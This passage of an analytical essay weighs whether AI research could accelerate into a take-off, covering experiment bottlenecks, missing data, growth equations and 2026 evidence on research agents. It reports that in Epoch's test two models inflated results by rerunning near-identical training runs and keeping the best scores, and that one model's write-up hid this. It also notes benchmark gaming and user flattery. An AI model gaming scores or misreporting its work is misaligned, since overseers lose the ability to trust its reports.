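| Time left for experiments | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years and 2 days | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1 year and 2 days | 10 times |
| 3 months | About 3 months | 39 times |
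| 1 month | About 1 month | 113 times |

Yudkowsky considered a similar case in the MIRI reply and guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster, with computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, might make progress 50 times as fast. By the formula, waiting could then take only about 2 per cent of the original time. He assumed that the researchers would choose smaller and quicker experiments, which is plausible in a field whose experiments run on computers.

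Elsewhere, running experiments side by side can save time. Edison's 1,600 materials could all have been tested in the same week, given enough glass-blowers. This is harder when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose the five years consist of ten rounds of six months, and each round has four possible outcomes. A laboratory could run two rounds at once by preparing for all four outcomes of the first, which takes five experiments instead of two. Doing this throughout would halve the waiting and raise the total from ten experiments to 25. Running all ten rounds at once would take 349,525 experiments. Parallel work can therefore save years when money is plentiful, but it soon becomes too expensive unless somebody can rule out most of the outcomes in advance.

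Intelligence should help rule out bad designs. When Lee put his objection to Bostrom in an interview, Bostrom answered that a smarter designer could avoid designs that depend on exact measurements and choose ones that will work without them, like Lego bricks that click into place. Lee was not persuaded, because he thinks a good idea is only a small part of the work. Bostrom's answer doesn't help much when the question is about what happens over time. A trial of whether a drug protects people for five years takes five years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result, and they need long trials to learn which signs are reliable.

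### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee also argues that much of the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads and in private databases. He borrows this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered across the economy. A computer used for one job can be switched to another, but knowledge of French literature does not help anyone design rockets. Much like Hanson, Lee therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips, with no single system far ahead in everything.

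Reed distinguishes more sharply between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. Program code is a record of the work itself, which is one reason he gives for why models have learned to code so well. For most other work, models have only descriptions and advice, and he compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. His example is Claude, which can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but does not play it very well. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to code as well as they do would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is about five million years of full-time work. He thinks most occupations still lack a comparable record of the work.

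AI may learn to get by on much less data, as people do, but Reed points out that this would not help where there is no relevant data at all. Few occupations are in that position, though. Factories keep sensor logs, hospitals keep records and offices keep years of email, so a large part of the problem is getting permission to use this data. Reed expects its owners to have more bargaining power than they realise.

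Lee has a different doubt about learning from text. A student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks gains little by reading 200, because the other 180 mostly repeat the same knowledge. He therefore suspected that AI would level off near human ability on many tasks. Mathematics has since become a counterexample, because AI has proved theorems that were in no textbook. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives another. Predictions of protein structure had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. AlphaFold learned much that people had missed in the published structures, but laboratories first had to measure those structures, which took several decades.

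### Reactions that do not exist yet

Some data are missing because the events that would produce them have not happened. Reed argues that customers' preferences become known only when somebody offers them a product and they either buy it or don't. A data centre can't simulate this because the information doesn't exist yet. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning each game in detail, but the other players' actions make his plans useless within minutes.

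Better simulators are only a partial remedy. Lee writes in the subtitle of Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data. A single set of measurements can support millions of practice runs, as it may in simulated driving, so the need for data is less of an obstacle than it sounds. But measurements of how people behave go out of date once people start responding to the AI.

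Knowing a system's rules perfectly may not be enough to predict it far ahead. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* shows that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce off a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of a disk. Measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. More computing power would not extend the prediction once the precision of that measurement was the limit.

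The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast take-off in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that there are few real tasks in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it did in chess. Chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but they suspect that in many other fields trained people already come close to the irreducible error, the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the available information. They therefore predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

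AI has become much better at forecasting since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on the site Metaculus, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. A tie with the professionals is still consistent with their prediction. If they are right about the irreducible error, progress should now slow sharply rather than continue past the human level, as it did in chess and Go. The same contests should show within a year or two whether it does.

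### Knowing whether it worked

A system can improve at something only if it can tell when it has done better. Reed thinks this requirement will mislead an AI company that lets its models improve one another in a closed data centre. The models would have to rely on benchmarks, and by Goodhart's law a measure stops being good when people make it their target. He calls the likely outcome a "Goodhart Singularity", in which scores rise sharply while ability outside the laboratory hardly improves.

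Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software. He reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. A model that scores 60 per cent may therefore produce a usable repair only about 30 per cent of the time. If further training raises the score to 80 per cent by teaching the model what the graders accept, the share of usable repairs might not rise. This happens even in programming, which has better automatic checks than almost any other kind of work. Reed asks how a model could tell from a test alone whether its successor had become better at winning a presidential election.

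A flawed measure can still be useful if people periodically check it against reality. A coding model's developers could ask maintainers to review a few hundred repairs after each round of training, then correct the graders accordingly. This would take days, so it would slow self-improvement without stopping it. The same kind of check would take ten years for a strategy that takes ten years to pay off.

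Reed also considers whether a system could avoid all of this by becoming so good at learning on the job that it could leave the data centre knowing little about business or politics and pick them up within moments. He doubts that designers could build such a system, because they would need a varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods. His doubt is reasonable but not decisive. DeepMind's AdA became a quick learner through simulation alone, though only for tasks close to those it had practised.

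### Two thought experiments about physics

The dispute depends heavily on how much a very intelligent system could work out from existing data. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set in a world where the average person would have an IQ of 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, and the changes turn out to carry a message. Physicists and code-breakers study it bit by bit, and they learn far more from a few frames of a picture than its senders would have thought possible. Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, which the pseudonymous blogger titotal quotes and disputes: a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

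Three frames contain very little information about gravity. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so it takes a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by less than one part in a billion for an apple near the ground, while a picture with 1,000 rows of pixels shows the apple's position to about one part in 1,000. The camera would have to be more than a million times as precise to tell the theories apart. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses under consideration, and perhaps not the leading one. That may be true, but a system that has thought of the right theory along with thousands of wrong ones still needs observations to choose between them.

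Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more practical test. According to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is a much fairer problem than the apple. Physicists in 1911 already had special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces. They also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. General relativity accounts for that figure, so a system that found the theory could have checked it immediately against existing observations. To check the theory's prediction about how the sun bends starlight, it would have had to wait for a suitable eclipse, as astronomers did until 1919.

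If a system passed the test, it would show that the record of a science can contain a major discovery nobody has yet inferred from it. Physics is the most favourable case, though, because a few exact laws cover a very wide range of observations. A failure would be hard to interpret, since far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on.

### Two results from biology

Biology is messier than physics, but a 2026 result shows how far computation alone can get in it. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, equivalent to ten years of one person's working time. The sequences were already in the databases, but people had underused them. In early October, however,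 nobody yet knew what the new system does, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

How much of the search the agents did by themselves is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, as The New York Times (September 2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

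The other result directly tests Bostrom's idea that a smarter designer needs fewer trials. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins meant to bind to chosen target molecules. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and pick the candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

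If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory needs to test 26 of them to be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one that binds. At a 1 per cent chance, it would need to test nearly 300. Designs for the same target probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true numbers are higher. Since a laboratory can test dozens of proteins at once, an 11 per cent success rate is high enough to make this step quick. But the designers could not tell in advance which designs would bind, or they would not have tested the other 89 per cent. To become a medicine, a protein that binds must also be safe and help patients, and finding that out takes as long as patients take to get better or worse.

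### Learning from a billion users

If the missing facts are out in the world, AI companies can try to collect them by putting their models to work there. Narayanan wrote in slides for a World Bank conference that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. He expects this to be slow, citing self-driving cars, which took decades.

However, chatbots have spread much faster than self-driving cars, and more than a billion people use AI. A company with a billion users could test a new version on 1 per cent of them for a day and get results from ten million people. If 80 per cent of users finish a certain task with the old version, a test of that size would easily detect a rise to 80.1 per cent. The company can then put what it learns into every copy of the model, a way of pooling experience that no human profession has ever had. All of AlphaGo Zero's games fed into one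 network in the same way.

This works best for results that arrive quickly. A one-day test shows whether users liked some mortgage advice, but not whether they could still afford the payments five years later. If the company trains on what users like, it may produce a model that flatters them. This is Reed's measurement problem with real people in place of a benchmark.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Narayanan tried to find out what evidence would change their minds. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gave two reasons to expect delay on Narayanan's view: companies have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs for a system that still has faults. Narayanan agreed, and added that the consequences of a mistake matter as much as the amount of data available. An error is tolerable in a research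 report, where the reader will catch it, but not when an AI is spending its user's money.

Cotra asked what would follow if training on games, code and simulations carried over to messier work. Narayanan said that significant transfer, or truly convincing simulators, would count strongly against his view. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents that reliable. Experiments on transfer so far mostly support him, since the gains were small outside neighbouring subjects.

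They still disagreed about how much of the world has to change before a take-off becomes dangerous. Narayanan expects the effects on the economy to build up over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. He and Kapoor add in their guide that self-improvement won't remove the obstacles, because they lie outside the system and a better technical design doesn't affect them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that self-improvement will produce models so capable that judgements about what AI cannot do will no longer apply. It is hard to see how more capable models would shorten a five-year drug trial, but an AI would not need to finish one to do something drastic.

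Cotra says it may take a very long time for AI to take over every job, because that depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms. But she thinks the first explosive consequences could come much sooner, from people who ignore regulations or from the AI companies themselves. She worries most about companies that use their models almost entirely for further AI research, so that the outside world sees little until late in the process. Narayanan told her that his views would change substantially if records from inside the companies showed that staff were letting AI lead teams, decide what to buy and move large sums of money.

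## Whether AI research can be practised like a game

AI researchers can write code, run it and measure the result without patients, voters or customers, so they avoid many of the delays that slow down medicine and business. That is why P5 matters so much to the argument. If AI becomes very good at AI research, each gain in its ability could speed up the next, and the stronger systems could then work on the harder fields. AlphaZero did no AI research, though self-play programs like it look like an early case of such a loop because they improve by learning from their own games.

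### What stayed the same while AlphaZero improved

Only the parameters of AlphaZero's network changed during training. DeepMind's researchers had chosen the learning rule, tree search, network size and number of chips, and these stayed fixed throughout. Getting better at chess did not help the program find a better learning rule, because it could only evaluate positions and choose moves.

Learning within a fixed algorithm levels off. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four of its nine hours of chess training and gained much less in the remaining five. Jones's experiments with Hex suggest why, since each tenfold increase in computing power brought a similar gain in Elo. At that rate, a program training on fixed hardware would gain about as much between its first and tenth day as between its tenth and hundredth.

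In recursive self-improvement, AI changes the parts that stayed fixed in AlphaZero, such as the training method. In Go, people made those changes. For example, Wu's redesign of the training method let KataGo overtake ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computing power. It would have been recursive self-improvement if KataGo had found the new method itself and the stronger version had then found another.

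Christiano had this difference in mind when he discussed take-off with Yudkowsky in September 2021. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he agreed that "if AI-improving-AI was like AlphaZero, then it would happen extremely fast", but he doubted that it would be like AlphaZero. He argued that researchers can measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human help, and he expected the scores to rise gradually. He asked why a community of AI systems would make almost no progress by itself and then suddenly make a great deal.

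Yudkowsky answered that abilities can take off above a certain level, as they did when humans evolved from earlier hominids. He also thought a nearly complete system could be almost useless. A self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations has little economic value if nobody can predict when it will meet the other 1 per cent. An AI researcher that could do everything except notice its own mistakes might be similarly useless.

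### How much of AI research resembles a game

AI research meets some of the conditions for a closed domain very well. Code either runs or crashes, and a computer can calculate a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A small independent project, *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, turns this into something close to a game. A language model with 14 billion parameters edits the script that trains a much smaller model. Remote machines run the edited script, and the resulting loss is the first model's reward. The project ran 495 training steps this way.

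Bigger experiments take too much computing time to repeat as often as games of self-play. OpenRSI, a research community, is building tasks in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools) try to improve on the methods people used to develop real models. A fixed program scores their attempts. One run of its sample task in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes 18,432 hours on an H100, a powerful NVIDIA chip. A million H100s would need about ten years to run this task as many times as AlphaGo Zero played Go in three days, even though the largest model in the task has only about 2.5 billion parameters.

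Practising on small models takes less compute but can teach the wrong lessons. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Other ideas can even do harm at small scale. An AI that practised only on small runs might learn to reject some of the most valuable ideas, much as a program trained in a faulty simulator learns habits that fail in reality.

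It is also unclear what the score should be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. An AI researcher rewarded only for lowering pretraining loss would have had no reason to look for that improvement, while one rewarded for benchmark scores might learn to exploit the benchmarks.

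AI research is more like a game than medicine is, but less like one than mathematics is. A proof checker returns the same result however long the proof took to find, whereas a finding that one training method beats another depends on the size of the test, the choice of measure and sometimes luck.

### When gains feed on themselves

A simple equation from the economics of growth helps to show when a loop speeds up and when it fades:

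dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the overall pace, and r is how strongly current capability affects the speed of progress. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, four values of r lead to very different futures.

| r | Kind of growth | A after 6 months | A after 1 year | A after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same amount every year | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
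| 0.5 | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | Exponential, with a constant doubling time | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, with ever shorter doublings | 2 | Infinite | – |

Each doubling takes longer than the one before if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. In the second case, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. Those who use such models think the equation could describe a long period of rapid growth before something else limits it.

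To see where r comes from, start with a standard equation for research:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many people produce less than twice as much. β is above 0 if new ideas get harder to find as A rises. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software and AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of chips C, the amount of AI labour is C × A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting C × A for L gives A the exponent 1 + λ − β. The loop therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next.

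Authors define r differently. Davidson divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In steady growth, the equation above makes this ratio λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 by the first definition and 1.5 by Davidson's. Under both definitions, growth accelerates when r is above 1, but published values other than 1 can't be compared across definitions.

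Ord points out that this version of the model describes growth in the quantity of AI labour but not in its intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he also thinks that even unlimited computing power might not make current designs good at tasks with no clear way to score the answers.

### How long each round takes

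The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a better AI has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next. In August 2026, Ord showed that with this delay, growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the gain from each round. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

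The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Even adding the same small amount in each round would then reach infinity.

Very fast growth is still possible with a fixed generation time. If each round makes AI 20 per cent better, three-month rounds multiply capability by 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, in a year. Monthly rounds multiply it by about nine, and weekly rounds by about 13,000. Daily rounds would multiply it by nearly 10²⁹, which is absurd, so a loop that short must run out of 20 per cent gains long before the year ends.

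Ord expects very short loops to stop producing gains because they change only a small part of the system. An agent can take seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but if the underlying model stays the same, it will soon find most of the useful changes. Designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

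In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a loop in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose people take two years to double the speed of computers, and AI then takes over the research. The AI researchers run twice as fast on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, then three months and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computer speed becomes infinite.

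If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips, the first five doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. The total gain after four years is 2⁵, or 32 times, instead of infinite. The table shows how this result changes with the minimum doubling time.

| Shortest possible doubling | Total gain after 4 years | Total gain after 5 years |
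|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – |
| 1 month | 64 times | About 260,000 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times |

A minimum doubling time removes the asymptote, but the danger may remain. Once the doublings stop getting shorter, growth is exponential, and with a one-month minimum, speed multiplies by 4,096 every year. Ord adds that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

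The length of a real round is therefore one of the most useful facts an AI company could publish, and Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report it. For now there are only outside guesses. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter gw cites estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, and infers that five to six months separated two recent OpenAI models built on new pretraining. With rounds that long, progress within a year depends mainly on the size of the gain from each round.

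### What AI agents can do in research

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

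Hours of work measure input, and an agent may accomplish much less in an hour than a person does. The same report shows that agents depended on people to stay on course. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

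In the November follow-up, agents working alone completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times the figure for mid-August. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

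A doubling in seven months is rapid, but it fits Christiano's expectation of gradual improvement better than Yudkowsky's comparison with the nearly complete car. Agents that fail at more than half of these tasks are evidently still worth a lot of money to the researchers who use them. But the figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and the work they kept is probably harder to automate. Work that people still do at the old speed, like experiments that take a fixed time, limits how much faster the whole project can get.

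Epoch AI tested something closer to a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

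Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar clock time and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure was 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol copied.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention them. If repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will typically score about 1.5 points above the average, although the method has not improved. A loop that rewarded such scores would train its AI researchers to repeat runs in search of lucky results.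 People would then have to check every result, which would slow the loop down again.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra did best by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper. This suggests that implementing a known idea is still difficult, as is coming up with a new one.

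*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reached a similar result with a different method. Agents did all the engineering on two research questions that researchers had already studied but not yet published on. Those researchers then judged the agents' answers and rejected both.

These tests are small. Epoch compared its models with a single invention, and Kirgis and colleagues used two questions. Even so, they are the most direct evidence about original research, and they show agents failing to judge correctly what counts as a real improvement. Epoch notes that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

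### Has progress at AI companies sped up?

Agents that cannot do a whole project may still speed up the people who can. METR spent months investigating whether this had happened at Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

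Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on METR's investigation. She reports that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, on the company's own version of Epoch's capability index. METR concluded that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, but the public report omits its reasons for that conclusion and most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up.

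Cotra argues that if overall progress doubles, the researchers' work must have sped up by much more. Progress comes from using more computing power in training and from finding better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. She estimates a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3.

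Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two are equally important:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits her estimate well. However, their impressions and an assumed formula are both weak evidence about the true number.

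OpenAI's data show a different kind of acceleration. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that developers should track this number because most abilities of modern AI rest on how well the model learned to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

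AI that improves AI could produce a bend like this, but so could ordinary delays. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computers already in place for a larger run. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which supports gw's account. It also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could come from how OpenAI made the measurements.

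Other measures do not show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a METR note on why two indexes of capability stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had warned in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

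Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that capability among downloadable models with the same pretraining loss rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Roughly half of the best models' progress therefore came from something other than better prediction of text.

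The case for acceleration is stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because METR measured capability directly and looked into the cause. But outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's reasoning. The evidence so far supports a loop in which AI helps people work faster, but does not show whether each gain makes the next come sooner.

### Whether experiments will hold research back

The most common objection to an explosion in AI research is that testing ideas requires chips. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster researchers can write and debug code in hours instead of days but still have to wait for time on large computers, so more labour only lengthens the queue for hardware.

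An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August, new security rules restricted research on Astra, and over the following week the company's use of chips for that class of model fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing power had grown too, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed.

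Cotra's formula already includes this limit, so ten times as much labour makes algorithms improve only about three times as fast. The limit gets tighter as AI takes on more of the work. In the example where algorithms and computing power each contributed half, quadrupling the overall rate of progress would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, because (7 + 1)/2 = 4. That takes 49 times the labour, compared with nine times to double the rate, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

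A stricter version of the objection is that labour cannot replace computing power at all beyond a certain point. If every useful idea needs a test of a fixed size, a thousand times as many ideas will not help once the chips are fully occupied. The reply is that better researchers can choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and make each run use less computing power. METR's investigation partly supports this reply. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

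*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some support to both sides. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. Progress can therefore be fast without ever-larger training runs. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can use a great deal of it on experiments that never become a product.

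I think the limit on experiments is a good reason to doubt that a thousandfold increase in AI labour would speed up progress anywhere near as much. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the pace of progress could double once or twice more, especially while companies are still buying more chips.

### Whether software alone could cause an explosion

Davidson and Daniel Eth have studied the case in which the supply of chips hardly grows and all the acceleration comes from better software. As Ord describes their 2025 work, AI could speed up the training of its successors, so that each generation arrives sooner. They expect this acceleration to end eventually, because training will reach some minimum length.

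Davidson illustrates two outcomes after AI has taken over software research. If r, as he defines it, is above 1, improvement becomes explosive within about five to eight months. If r is below 1, progress fades as new ideas become too hard to find. The forecast therefore depends on whether the estimate of r is slightly above or slightly below 1.

Past data may overstate r. When a new algorithm is far more efficient than an old one, part of the measured gain may come from using it in a larger training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gains in language models depend on size in this way. During a software-driven explosion, training runs would not grow much, so the same discoveries would bring smaller gains.

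Davidson accepts the objection but considers its effect small, because he thinks companies probably compare their algorithms every few months and training runs grow little between comparisons. He illustrates the effect with an invented example in which a company trains its 2026 model with three times as much computing power as its 2025 model. To match the 2026 model, the old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much computing power as it used. When the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, their advantage is 2.5 times.

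But even a modest correction could change the forecast. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and log 2.5 is only about 76 per cent of log 3.3. An estimate of 1.3 for r would therefore fall to about 0.99, from just above the dividing line to just below it. Davidson's numbers are made up, and he asks companies to publish the real ones. Ord is more pessimistic about what we could learn from such data, because a process near the line is very sensitive to small differences, and returns over a limited period do not determine what happens later.

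The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would accelerate for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance. For the first point, he cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

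That example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds. Research effort grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over roughly the same four decades. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still came with about five doublings of density, so r by Davidson's definition was about five, far above 1. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, the loop would have sped up. However, chipmakers also spent rapidly growing sums on factories, so the true return on research was probably lower.

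Thorstad's third point depends on the scale, since a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in a player's odds of winning. His second point is the hardest to answer, because it holds if there is just one step that AI cannot speed up, and nobody can list all the steps in advance. OpenAI's agents already do nearly four fifths of their monitoring tasks but only a quarter of one kind of coding, which is the unevenness he would expect. The unevenness may not last, since the same agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

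The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to do the remaining steps soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

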